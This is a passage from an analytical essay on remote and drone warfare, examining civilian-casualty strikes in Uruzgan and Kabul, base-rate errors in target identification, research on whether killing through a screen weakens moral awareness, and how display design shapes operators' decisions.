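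The reports became more alarming as they passed from one person to the next. When the Predator crew had reported one possible rifle, a headquarters log recorded 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons. A helicopter crew flying to the scene spoke of trucks with "heavy weapons". An hour later, the controller was still asking the Predator crew to look for something like a mortar, and they had not found one.

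After eight o'clock a military lawyer at the headquarters in Kandahar watched the same video, read the messages and saw no sign of hostile intent. He reasoned that the picture was so poor that anyone the analysts could recognise as a child must be fairly young. His superiors agreed to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know about this plan and ordered two other helicopters to attack. They destroyed all three vehicles at 08:46. One investigator put the convoy 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the gunship crew first saw it and about 15 kilometres away by the time of the attack. Holder puts the second distance at 21 kilometres.

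Observers reported women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25, and nobody found any weapons. The military's investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders named 23.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", CTV News reported. He found that the crew had ignored or played down information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force, and that command posts had failed to give the ground commander evidence that it was not a threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the allied forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others of lower rank. McHale found no breach of the law of war.

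The image misled both the crew and the analysts about the rifles and the women. But the analysts and the lawyer drew much better conclusions from it, so most of the fault lay in how the crew interpreted it. The ground commander could not see the video and others misinformed him, but he was not completely uninformed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports McHale's finding that the crew had led the commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. Yet the transcript shows that the pilot told the commander's controller about possible children and then an adolescent.

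Holder attributes the crew's mistakes to the rules of engagement. Because the rules required signs of hostile intent, the crew looked for weapons, men of fighting age and "tactical" movement instead of asking whether the passengers might be civilians. Holder admits that this is a single case, and the lawyer in Kandahar reached the opposite conclusion under the same rules. The rules may have influenced what the crew looked for, but they did not require the crew to explain away the absence of signs they expected.

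### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans in an attack at the city's airport. General Kenneth McKenzie described what followed at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Over 36 hours, American forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. A white Toyota Corolla, a common car in Kabul, came up repeatedly. On the morning of 29 August, American forces used up to six Reapers to watch a compound they linked to ISIS-K, and when a white Corolla stopped there, they followed it.

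Zemari Ahmadi, the driver, was an aid worker. A "strike cell" in Qatar interpreted his activities that day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

| Time | What happened | What the strike cell had been told or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | The Corolla reaches the compound, and a man there hands over a bag | The airport attack had also involved a computer bag |
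| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs at a building that housed an aid organisation | Intelligence at about this time described an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies |
| 14:00–15:47 | The car returns to the building, and men load the boot | They are loading explosives |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches it | He is part of the plot |
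| 16:53 | A missile hits the car, and a large fireball follows | The car contained explosives |

The missile killed three men and seven children. Investigators later decided that a propane tank was the likeliest cause of the fireball.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and found no violation of law. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that fit existing beliefs. The ordinary act of carrying jugs to a car looked suspicious because the car had stopped at a compound that the strike cell was already watching.

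In Kabul, the trouble began with how the strike cell applied intelligence it had received from others. Said thought the intelligence had probably been sound and that the mistake was to connect it with "that house and that car". McKenzie had been more confident about the house. He told reporters that it was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K and that fighters had launched rockets from there the next day. If he was right about the house, the cell had good reason to look at the car but still misread nearly everything it saw afterwards.

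The image mattered most just before the launch, when it showed some evidence of civilians that people found later, once they looked for it. The strike cell reported seeing only two men. When its members reviewed the footage after hearing of civilian deaths, they found a few partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. Said found evidence of a child in footage from two minutes before the launch. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Truthout, military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and judged within three hours that at least three children were dead, though they may have had later pictures to help them.

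McKenzie insisted that it was "not a rushed strike", because the cell had followed the car for eight hours, but he also said there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning what is normal for a person or place. These statements can both be true, because eight hours on one day gave the cell no ordinary day to compare it with. A week of observation might have shown Ahmadi going to the same office every morning.

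Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from one made under such pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, arguing that his account raises profound questions about the methods behind the whole programme. Judging strangers by suspicious behaviour is not unique to Kabul, and simple arithmetic shows why it is risky.

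### Why a suspicious man is often not a fighter

Suppose 1 man in 20 in an area is a fighter. Observers correctly flag 90% of the fighters but also wrongly flag 10% of the other men. The chance that a flagged man is a fighter is then about 32%, though a commander might conclude that it is 90%.

If observers watch 2,000 men, 100 of whom are fighters, and flag 90 of the fighters and 190 of the other 1,900, most of the 280 flagged men are harmless. The observers are fairly good at their job, but there are so many harmless men that even with a small error rate they wrongly flag many.

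Bayes' rule gives the same result. Before anyone flags a man, the odds that he is a fighter are 1 to 19. A fighter is nine times as likely to be flagged as anyone else (90% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, making them 9 to 19. That is a probability of 9/28, or about 32%.

More evidence can raise this figure a great deal, but only if it corrects the first mistakes.

| Evidence | Fighters still flagged | Others still flagged | Chance that a flagged man is a fighter |
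|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| Longer watching that cuts wrong flags from 10% to 2% | 90 | 38 | 70% |
| One look, then an independent source of the same quality | 81 | 19 | 81% |
| One look, then similar footage that repeats 80% of the wrong flags | 81 | 152 | 35% |

Watching for longer helps if it gives innocent people time to do something a fighter would not do. A man who was digging by the road might fill in the hole and plant a tree. But if observers have already decided he is a bomber, they will see the tree as camouflage, and the extra hours of watching will not correct their mistake.

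Two sources are independent if they go wrong for different reasons. A phone intercept does not depend on the camera's resolution, and a search of the car does not depend on how digging looks from above. The Florida analysts were only partly independent of the drone crew because they saw the same video. They could correct the crew's reasoning, but a shape that looked like a rifle could fool both groups. During the flight, the Predator pilot predicted that he would report something and then find that the analysts had "said the same thing". If they did, his confidence should have risen only slightly.

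A strike cell can also easily count one piece of evidence twice. Ahmadi's car looked suspicious partly because the cell had intelligence about a white Corolla, so the car's make and colour could not then confirm the suspicion. Similarly, if one team interpreted the pictures from all six Reapers in the light of the same intelligence, they did not amount to six independent judgements about a bag.

### The case for watching from far away

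Defenders of remotely piloted aircraft can accept all of this and still argue that the crews know more than most people who kill in war. Geographical Imaginations quotes the commander of a Predator and Reaper wing as saying of his crews, "Time is not our enemy. We own time." A crew can replay what it saw, watch a house for a day or ask an analyst in Florida for a second opinion, while an infantryman under fire from a house may have a few seconds to decide whether the figure in the window is holding a gun.

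*Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, published by E-International Relations, gives the most developed version of this argument. It separates a crew's physical distance from its "phronetic distance", meaning how far from the battlefield someone applies practical judgement. In 1998 the U.S. Navy fired cruise missiles from about 500 miles away at a place in Afghanistan where Osama bin Laden was expected. The missiles took hours to arrive, and the officer who launched them could not have learned that bin Laden had gone to Kabul instead. A Reaper crew may be thousands of miles farther away, but it can see a target change direction and respond. Lieutenant Clifton, a Reaper pilot, said that being outside the aircraft also made it easier to stay calm and keep the whole situation in mind.

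There is evidence that crews use this opportunity. Joseph Campo, a U.S. Air Force colonel, interviewed more than a hundred Predator and Reaper crew members, and 22 described stopping or delaying a strike because something did not seem right. All 22 believed that following directions would almost certainly have harmed civilians or caused other unintended damage. Clifton described three occasions when he told a controller that he was uncomfortable with a legal shot, and the controller agreed to wait. Another pilot, Captain Andy, received an attack message from a controller under fire. The sensor operator felt something was wrong, and the crew checked and found that the controller had sent the coordinates of his own side.

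These accounts show that remote crews can notice mistakes that people on the ground have missed, but not how often they do. A crew that misidentifies a target and never doubts the identification will not report holding fire, and a crew that stops a strike may never learn who the target was. Captain Andy's account is stronger evidence because the crew could check the coordinates.

Even the Uruzgan case offers some support to defenders of drones. Before the Predator arrived, the controller had been preparing to have the gunship fire between the vehicles and the troops to block the convoy. The drone crew then watched for nearly four hours, during which the children, the turn to the west and the lack of heavy weapons all gave reasons to reconsider. No infantry unit could have had so many chances to discover its mistake. But the gunship crew had held off attacking the vehicles because it could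 not establish that they were hostile. The drone crew supplied what the commander took to be the missing evidence, and without the video the commander might have had less reason to fire.

Long observation therefore helps only people who use it to test their first impression. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reported that senior officers think drones have vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, but that the video can also lead commanders to decide before they understand it. Said's recommendations were procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. The procedures to reduce bias could include assigning someone to explain how the person on the screen might be innocent. The planned search of the Uruzgan convoy would have done more, because soldiers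 could have looked inside the vehicles and spoken to the passengers.

### What an FPV pilot knows

Few of these advantages apply to an FPV pilot. *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* limits its argument to large aircraft and expresses doubt that a cheap quadcopter carrying a grenade would show its operator enough to exercise proper judgement. Jajcay's 2025 account of the Donbas supports that doubt, since the pilots he describes depended on other people for much of what they knew about a target.

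As an FPV drone closes in, its camera gets nearer to the target than a Reaper ever does. But the pilot gets the best view in the last seconds, when there is least time to use it, and sometimes the video cuts out before then.

Where a pilot is flying may matter more than what the camera shows. Suppose that nearly all civilians have left a front line, and 19 out of 20 people across it are enemy soldiers. The observers from the earlier example, who flag 90% of fighters and 10% of others, would be right about 99% of the people they flagged. An FPV pilot there can therefore know very little about an individual and still usually be right about which army he belongs to. In a town where only 1 person in 20 was a soldier, the same observers with the same cameras would be right about only 32% of the people they flagged. A pilot who learned to identify targets at the deserted front would therefore be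 dangerous if he kept the same habits in a place where civilians still live.

A pilot also cannot infer from the base rate whether a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the law protects soldiers in either condition. The pilot has to learn this from the picture or from a colleague who can see better. Severe wounds are a serious possibility in Jajcay's account, because another weapon had already struck most of the targets his team's drones hit. If such a target is a person rather than a vehicle, he may already be unable to fight when the drone arrives.

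Checks made after a strike cannot inform the decision to strike. Ukraine counts only verified losses, which guards against claims of hits that never happened, but a clear recording of an explosion does not show what the pilot knew about the person beforehand. Jajcay's success rate has a similar limit, because a team can hit its intended target and still have chosen the wrong one. A pilot whose fibre-optic drone waits beside a road can watch for hours instead of minutes, but only from one low viewpoint. The pilot may learn a lot about the traffic and still know almost nothing about who is in the next car.

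## Does killing through a screen weaken the sense of what is at stake?

An operator can correctly identify the man on the screen and still not understand what it means to kill him. Royakkers and van Est expected this to happen often because they thought screens make targets seem less than human. Many people who have worked with drone crews believe instead that close-up video makes killing harder for a Reaper crew than for most airmen. Both sides rely heavily on how operators feel, which is a poor guide to what they understood when they made the decision.

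### The argument from distance

Dave Grossman, a retired American lieutenant colonel, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that people strongly resist killing at close range and that this resistance fades as distance grows. A soldier with a bayonet has to see the other man's fear, while a bomber crew sees smoke. Grossman also thought killing from behind was easier because the killer does not see the victim's face.

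The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, gives the example of Captain William Parsons, who armed the atomic bomb on the way to Hiroshima. Parsons said he knew what was about to happen to the Japanese but had no particular feelings about it. Coeckelbergh adds that other people have already put the person on the screen on a list and labelled him, so the pilot may never see him as anything but a target and may therefore have no sympathy to overcome.

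Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes eight ways in which people avoid guilt for harming others. They can point to a worthy cause, use a euphemism for the harm, compare it with something worse, pass responsibility to superiors, spread it across a group, ignore the results, blame the victims or dehumanise them. A screen makes some of these easier, especially ignoring the results if the camera doesn't show them. But an infantryman can also point to his orders and call a killing "neutralising". In The Psychologist, Bandura applied the idea to soldiers in general. *Eerily Just Validating*, a study based on interviews with American and Ukrainian soldiers, also looks beyond the weapon to the institutions that change how soldiers see themselves so that they can kill. There is therefore reason to expect some disengagement in any army, but less reason to expect more of it among Reaper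 crews, who usually have to look at the results.

### The argument from intimacy

Coeckelbergh thinks modern cameras partly undo the effect of distance, because a pilot who watches people for long enough starts to imagine their lives. He calls this "empathic bridging". One of his examples is Colonel Scott Brenton, a Reaper pilot who described watching parents with their children and seeing kids play football. Brenton's hair stood on end when he fired. Coeckelbergh doesn't claim that empathy generally stops pilots from killing.

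An article in The Psychologist replying to Bandura quotes a British pilot who might watch one man for weeks. The pilot learned when the man ate and when he drove to the mosque, and saw him play with his children. After the strike, the crew stayed and watched people bring the man's body to his family.

Blair and House (2017) build a theory from such stories in *Avengers in Wrath*. Dave Blair flew gunships and then Predators, and Karen House counselled drone crews. They accept Grossman's idea but think the distance that matters is psychological. How close a crew feels to a target depends on how clearly the camera shows him and how long they watch. A Reaper crew is more like a sniper, who has a clear view and time to watch, than an artillery gunner, who has little time and no clear view. They add that crews have to imagine themselves in a target's position to hit him. For example, a sensor operator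 may guess that a man will run when he hears the missile, and move the laser to where he will be.

However, a crew can predict what someone will do without caring about him, as a hunter can predict where a deer will run. Surveillance can also bring a crew closer to its own side than to the people on the screen. Blair and House describe hearing the emotion in a ground soldier's voice and the firefight behind him, whereas the people on the screen are silent. The Predator crew in Uruzgan watched the passengers for hours without growing closer to them, and the pilot's stated concern was for the soldiers.

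One of Blair and House's cases is stronger evidence of awareness. A pilot who was himself a parent waited for hours until his target, who helped to organise terrorism, had walked far enough from his child that the strike would not hurt the child. The child then came back and began to put the pieces of his father's body together, and the pilot asked for another crew to take over. Blair and House use the case to show how deeply crews can be affected, but the wait is better evidence of awareness than the pilot's distress, because it came before the shot and delayed it.

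Jeangène Vilmer also calls it a myth that distance makes operators indifferent. The French crews he interviewed worked in the theatre of war, so the interviews don't show how crews on another continent feel. But like those crews, they saw the people they killed only on a screen, which may matter more than physical distance.

### Ladybirds

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, tested this with colleagues in 2017. They chose ladybirds as victims because most people like them. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports more than 330 student participants, while Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports 317.

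The researchers showed each student a black box with a conveyor belt on top and demonstrated how it dropped ladybirds into a grinder. They then gave the student ten ladybirds in clear capsules and asked him or her to kill at least two, to test the machine properly. The student could kill all ten. The machine was a fake, and no insects died.

Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others saw and heard it over Skype, and the researchers told some of them that it was nearby and the rest that it was across the country in Virginia. Students on Skype killed more ladybirds than those in the room, but it made little difference where they thought the machine was. Rutchick's team concluded that the effect came from psychological remoteness rather than physical distance. If the same is true of soldiers, moving a crew from Nevada to a base near the fighting would do little to restore their inhibitions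 as long as they still worked through a screen.

The experiment is good evidence that a video link can make people more willing to kill something, but weaker evidence that it makes them understand less about what they are doing. The students on Skype may have known just as well as those beside the grinder that the insects would die, but found killing them less unpleasant. None of the students had a serious reason to kill a third ladybird, whereas soldiers have orders and usually believe in a cause. The comparison with killing in the same room also favours the alternatives to drones, because many strikes would otherwise come from jets or artillery, whose crews are also far from their victims.

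Students who killed more ladybirds also reported fewer negative emotions, according to CSUN Today. Killing may have numbed them, or students who were less bothered by it may have killed more. The experiment can't separate these explanations because students chose how many to kill.

### Medical advice by video

The 2015 experiment in Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish's *Making Decisions From a Distance* used a person instead of an insect and did not involve killing. An actor in her early twenties asked each participant for advice about two medical problems, either across a table or by video. Participants needed no medical expertise.

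In the first problem, she could choose a painless treatment with a 20–25% chance of the illness returning, or a very painful one after which it would almost certainly not return. In the second, she could add a drug to her allergy treatment that had an 85% chance of giving her two more years without symptoms and a 15% chance of giving her two fewer.

Overall, video made no significant difference to the advice, but it did for "interdependent" participants, who define themselves more by their relationships than by their own achievements.

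| Advice | Participants | Face to face | By video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the painful treatment | Interdependent | 44% | 91% |
| Have the painful treatment | Independent | 91% | 84% |
| Add the risky drug | Interdependent | 66% | 100% |
| Add the risky drug | Independent | 66% | 47% |

Interdependent participants also reported weaker feelings for the woman when they saw her on video. This fits the idea that a screen weakens sympathy most in people who rely on seeing how others feel. But the sample was small, because the researchers kept only 46 of 74 participants after excluding those who suspected the actor or failed an attention check. The four groups averaged 11 or 12 people each, so if two people in a group had answered differently, its percentage would have changed by about 17 points.

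The painful treatment, which Lee and colleagues call the more "dehumanising" choice, may also be the better advice. A person who cares about a friend might well tell her to put up with pain now to avoid a second treatment. The drug also offers an average gain of 1.4 symptom-free years (0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2). Participants on video reported putting slightly more effort into assessing the woman's situation, and they did not rate her as less human. Some of them may have felt less and thought more carefully. An operator could do the same, though operators don't usually see their targets as people who have come to them for help.

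### Who gets dehumanised, and does it matter?

Royakkers and van Est's argument also depends on people being readier to kill someone they see as less human. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested this in five experiments with a total of 1,365 American internet users. They define dehumanising someone as thinking him less capable of planning, feeling pain, loving or hating. They call violence "instrumental" if the harm is a means to something else, and "moral" if the attacker thinks the victim deserves it.

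In one of the experiments, the researchers asked some participants about drone strikes that kill Iraqi civilians as a side effect, and others about strikes that kill Islamic State terrorists. The less human participants thought the civilians were, the more they approved of the strikes that killed them. The correlation was −0.34, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. How human participants thought the terrorists were had no detectable relationship with approval for killing them. In a separate experiment, participants who saw the victims as less human were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal testing, but there was no detectable relationship for executions and killing enemy soldiers.

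Correlations cannot show which attitude came first, so a third experiment varied the description of the victim. Participants imagined breaking a man's thumb, either for two million dollars or because he had recruited poor young women into prostitution. He was described to some as John, aged 29, ambitious, imaginative and insecure, and to others only as "a man". On a seven-point scale, their average willingness to hurt him for money was 3.90 for John and 4.64 for the anonymous man. When the reason was his crimes, the description made almost no difference (4.13 and 4.04).

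The last two experiments reversed the question and tested whether thinking about harming someone changes how human he seems. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for ten dollars rated him as less human than participants who did not imagine hurting him did. When they imagined pricking him as a punishment, they rated him as slightly more human, and the increase was clearer if he was asleep.

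These results suggest that Royakkers and van Est should have worried less about operators dehumanising their targets and more about operators dehumanising nearby civilians. An operator who believes that a fighter deserves to die may not need to dehumanise him, and seeing his humanity more clearly might not save him. Civilians are in more danger from dehumanisation because their deaths are a side effect, and the operator's concern for them could help stop the strike. A screen that shows the target's face in detail but the family next door only as grey shapes could therefore weaken the operator's awareness of the people for whom it matters most.

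These results call for some caution because all the harm was imaginary and participants were answering questions online for 25 cents. In the thumb experiment, the difference between the two motives was only marginally significant, so it is fairly weak evidence that dehumanising matters when people harm for money but not when they harm to punish. Critics also thought the definition of dehumanisation was too narrow. Calling someone vermin, for example, can express hatred without denying that he has a mind. *Reply to Fincher et al* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2018) defends the definition as deliberately precise. Soldiers can also have both motives at once, or neither very strongly if they think of killing as simply a job.

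### What surveys of drone crews show

Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* describes two large American studies of drone crews' mental health. One used military health records from 2003 to 2011 and found that drone operators had mental-health problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The other surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 10–18% of military personnel returning from deployment.

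These figures count against the claim that drone crews suffer unusually badly, but also against the claim that their work doesn't affect them. But the comparisons are hard to interpret. People returning from a deployment may have been shot at or seen friends die, while drone crews based at home have not. A lower rate of PTSD among drone crews might therefore reflect their safety rather than how they feel about killing. Pilots of crewed aircraft are a closer comparison, but they also face risks in the air and seldom watch the people they have killed.

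Neither study identified what caused the symptoms. Some operators in a large sample will never have fired a weapon, and long shifts can exhaust people whether or not they kill anyone. Operators may also hide symptoms if they fear losing their security clearance. The figures are over a decade old and describe American crews of large aircraft, so they can't be used to estimate how many Ukrainian or Russian FPV pilots have similar symptoms.

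### Moral injury

PTSD is an imperfect measure of how people feel about killing, because it often involves fear. Brandon Bryant, a former American sensor operator, said he wasn't afraid but had been through something "soul-crushing". When an interviewer asked whether he had PTSD, he said his problem was more a moral injury.

Enemark uses the term "moral injury" for the harm people suffer when they judge that they have betrayed their own deep beliefs about how a good person behaves. Operators may have followed every rule and hit a lawful target, and still feel that they did something terrible. Enemark thinks drone operators may be particularly vulnerable because they kill people who cannot hurt them, they go home to their families straight afterwards, and the camera can restore their sense that the person they are about to kill is human.

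Armed forces often choose drones because they seem to put none of their own people at risk. Enemark concludes that if operators suffer moral injury, this is false, and concern for them is another reason for restraint, in addition to concern for the people under the drone. He aims to draw attention to the risk, not to measure it, so his argument depends on moral injury being common enough to matter. He notes that operators who have spoken publicly generally reject comparisons with video games, but that very few have spoken. Those who were deeply affected may be more likely to do so.

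Royakkers and van Est described operators as potentially too unaffected by killing. If Enemark is right, moral injury also poses a problem for this view, but an operator can be unaffected at the time and injured later. Someone who fired without much thought might realize years afterwards what he had done, and his injury would then be evidence of the detachment that Royakkers and van Est feared.

### What Ukrainian pilots say about it

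*Never look at the face* (Terajima, 2026) reported in late November on interviews with six former Ukrainian drone pilots. They flew small drones near the front and killed soldiers who had invaded their country, so their situation was very different from that of a Reaper crew in Nevada. The pilots also differed a lot from one another.

Dmytro Havinskyi, who dropped explosives from small quadcopters until 2023, had a rule never to look at a Russian soldier's face before killing him, because he feared it might stay with him for the rest of his life. He had also served in the infantry, and he said the video worked like a filter that made a death easier to live with afterwards. He remembered killings the way he would remember a frightening film, and he was usually fine the next day. Between flights he drank coffee and walked his dog. But he felt something still "lingering" inside him, and a war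 story could bring the memories back.

Havinskyi's account gives some support to both theories. The screen protected him, as the distance thesis predicts, but not enough for him to rely on it. He needed a rule about avoiding faces because the camera was good enough to show them and he knew how seeing one would affect him. The rule was a way of managing his awareness, and he could only follow it deliberately because he already knew there was something to avoid.

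A pilot who follows the rule and looks away could also miss signs in a soldier's face or hands that he is surrendering or badly wounded. Havinskyi did not describe such a case. But if a pilot killed a surrendering soldier because he had chosen not to look, he would be partly to blame for his own ignorance, so it would be a poor excuse.

Serhii, who is 26, thinks he killed about 130 people. He sometimes compares this with the village where he was born, which now has 300 to 400 inhabitants and, he said, could not produce another 130 people in ten years. He too found the work easier than being in the infantry, because he didn't smell corpses or hear screams through the screen. His comparison shows that a person can grasp the scale of what he has done without dwelling on any one of the people he killed, but not whether he thought this way when he was flying.

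Mariia, aged 28, described killing Russian soldiers as a joy and compared it with playing a video game with her crew. Although she seems to be the kind of operator Royakkers and van Est warned about, she also said that she did not enjoy seeing people torn apart and that the excitement was a form of psychological protection, which suggests she knew there was something to protect herself from. She despises the soldiers and blames them for invading her country, which is closer to what Rai and colleagues call moral violence than to indifference. If hatred makes her ignore reasons to stop, a clearer picture might not help.

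The six people who agreed to talk to a journalist used the same kind of screen, but their responses ranged across avoidance, reflection and excitement. A group this small and self-selected cannot show what is typical. Peter Lee, who has studied British Reaper crews, told Terajima that how pilots experience killing probably depends on how empathetic they are, and that trauma can appear years later.

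A clear view of the target doesn't guarantee mercy either. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target in the eye* (Bellini, 2026) describes a Russian attack in which an FPV pilot saw a young civilian at close range and struck anyway.

### Why distress and calm prove so little

The article in The Psychologist that replies to Bandura infers from operators' trauma that they are morally engaged. But trauma after a killing does not show that operators understood what was at stake when they acted. A driver who kills a cyclist while looking at his phone may be distraught for years because he cares about what happened and now understands it, even though he was not paying attention at the time.

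This is a serious problem for drone crews because their distress may come from what they saw or learned after the strike. The British pilot in the article saw the man with his children before the strike and the grieving family after it. If he later has nightmares, either sight could have caused them, and the aftermath may well be the more upsetting. But only what he saw before the strike could have influenced his decision to fire. A crew might also learn days later that it killed the wrong person, and be distressed by information it didn't have when it fired.

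Biased memory adds to the problem. In *Recall of an Insect-Killing Experience*, Choi, Mcmanus and colleagues (2017) studied people who had taken part in a fake insect-killing task like Rutchick's and reported biased recall and lingering negative feelings. If people misremember killing insects in a laboratory, even an honest operator's memory of what he was thinking before a strike several years ago deserves some caution.

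Calm is also poor evidence of disengagement. Blair and House were puzzled to find that killing certain targets was less traumatic for crews who knew them better. They explain this by distinguishing "tragic" enemies, such as conscripts fighting for their country, from "malicious" ones, such as the leaders of Islamic State. Getting to know a tragic enemy makes killing him harder, while getting to know a malicious one makes it harder at first, then easier as his crimes become clear. Crews also seemed to cope better when they had discussed the reasons for a strike during hours of watching and agreed with those reasons.

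This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments by Rai and colleagues. But if distress is taken to show that a crew felt close to its target, and calm to show that it knew him well enough to condemn him, then no reaction could count against the explanation. To test it, researchers would have to ask crews what they thought of the target before the strike and compare their answers with how they felt afterwards. Blair and House report what they saw and heard as a pilot and a counsellor, and did not run such a test.

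A crew's moral judgement can also rest on bad information. The strike cell in Kabul was sure about Zemari Ahmadi. A crew that was equally sure could have fully agreed with the strike and felt calm about it, at least until it learned who he was.

The survey of 1,084 operators has the same weakness. Its 4.3% rate, about 47 people, would be the same whether all 1,084 fully understood what was at stake and most coped well, or only those 47 understood it.

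### What would have to be measured

To find out whether a screen weakens awareness, researchers would have to observe whether operators respond to reasons while they can still act on them. *Measuring the moral impact of operating “drones” on pilots in combat* (2014) describes an experiment designed to measure operators' "moral stress". This measurement is closer to the decision, but stress is a feeling, and measuring it doesn't show whether operators respond to reasons.

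A better test would change the reasons and see whether the decision changes too. Suppose that researchers give trained crews a long series of simulated strikes. In half of them the target is alone, and in the other half a child comes into view beside him shortly before the crew has to fire. The results for three crews might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Crew | Fires when the target is alone | Fires when a child is beside him | Drop |
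|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| B | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| C | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

Crew B is more willing to kill than crew A, much as students on Skype were more willing to kill ladybirds, but the child's presence still stops it almost every time. Crew C is as willing to kill as crew B, but the child's presence makes much less difference to its decision. Only crew C fits Royakkers and van Est's description of an operator who no longer responds properly to what is at stake. The ladybird experiment measured only willingness to kill, so it could not have distinguished crew B from crew C.

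Crew C might not have seen the child. To check, the researchers would need to stop the simulation at random moments and ask the crew who was in the picture and who might be hurt. They could also include strikes in which a friendly soldier comes into view. If a crew always notices the soldier and stops, but often fires after noticing a child, a failure to see isn't the explanation. To isolate the effect of the screen, they would need to give other crews the same facts in a different way, for example through the window of a simulated helicopter. Testing the same operators before their first strike and again after a year would show whether the work itself weakens their sense of what is at stake.

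Crews in a simulator know that nobody will die, which removes the stakes they are supposed to be aware of. Recordings of real missions would avoid this problem. Armed forces often have timestamped records of the video, the crew's conversation and the messages from analysts. Researchers could mark when a possible civilian first became visible, then check whether the crew noticed, mentioned the person, looked again or delayed the shot. They can already do this for one crew using the Uruzgan transcript. That crew had more than three hours to act on the first report of a child. But investigators usually examine strikes that went wrong, and a fair test would also need ordinary ones, including those that a crew decided not to carry out.

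## How do displays, controls and scoring change the decision?

Designers determine much of what an operator can notice and respond to. They decide whether a person appears as a moving picture or a red marker, how many steps it takes to fire, and what the operator sees afterwards. In the engineering paper *Building a Better WarBot* (2009), the philosopher Sparrow argued that remote weapons should give their operators "a vivid awareness of what is at stake", a phrase Royakkers and van Est later used. Some claims about how to create this awareness rest on experiments or real accidents, but many rest only on argument.

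### Live video or symbols?

Sparrow noted that by 2009 there were reports of exhaustion among Predator crews and strain on their families. One proposed remedy was to show crews abstract images instead of realistic video. Abstract images would probably cause less stress, and they would be easy to produce because the camera has already turned the scene into data. Royakkers and van Est called this remedy "photo shopping the war". The dilemma is that realistic video can harm operators, but abstract images protect them by hiding the people they may be about to kill.

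Designers can avoid part of this dilemma because operators need detail before a strike, while much of the detail that harms them comes afterwards. A clear picture beforehand can reveal a child, but seeing the child's body afterwards can no longer affect that decision. A display could show everything until impact, then let one person check the result while the others learn who died without seeing close-ups. Sparrow would probably object, since he wanted operators to see what force does to people so that they would learn to decide well. We would need an experiment to find out whether seeing bodies makes a crew more careful next time or only more numb.

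Symbols also affect control, whether or not they affect feelings. A marker labelled "hostile" supplies a judgement that the operator is supposed to make. The ground commander at Uruzgan had no video and relied on a count given in words, which was in effect an abstract display. In that count, two possible children became one adolescent.

A display can also leave out information that operators need. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display did not show how its altitude was changing, so they had to work this out during combat by comparing readings from different times. Mary Cummings cites the case in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) as an example of automated systems confusing or misleading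 the people relying on them.

The research that Royakkers and van Est cited against abstract images is weaker evidence because it was about social justice. It found that people who had to judge immediately were less accurate when they had received their information indirectly. Royakkers and van Est themselves extended that finding to symbols on a screen.

Symbols can still be useful. Speakers at the National Research Council's 2004 workshop on military robots favoured keeping interfaces as simple as the task allows, and thought that ground robots would need pictures built from laser and radar data. But they warned of delays in transferring a robot's live data to a map, which could leave a marker showing a man's earlier position. Adding symbols to the video makes more sense than replacing the video with them.

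### Experiments with blurred faces

Abstract images remove both facts and faces, which makes it hard to tell which loss matters. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and his colleagues tested the loss of faces separately by blurring only the face. They were inspired by an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which soldiers see their enemies through a filter that makes them look like monsters. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes their three experiments, in which about 200 people played two games.

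In each round, a player divided two dollars in steps of ten cents. Players kept whatever they did not give to a partner in the Dictator Game, while in the Charity Game that money went to the World Food Programme. Two of the experiments used photographs and the third used video calls, and the researchers blurred some of the faces.

Players were more selfish towards blurred partners in the Dictator Game, an effect that Rahwan's team considered robust. In the Charity Game, players gave more to the charity than to a blurred partner when the experiment used photographs, but more to the blurred partner when it used video calls.

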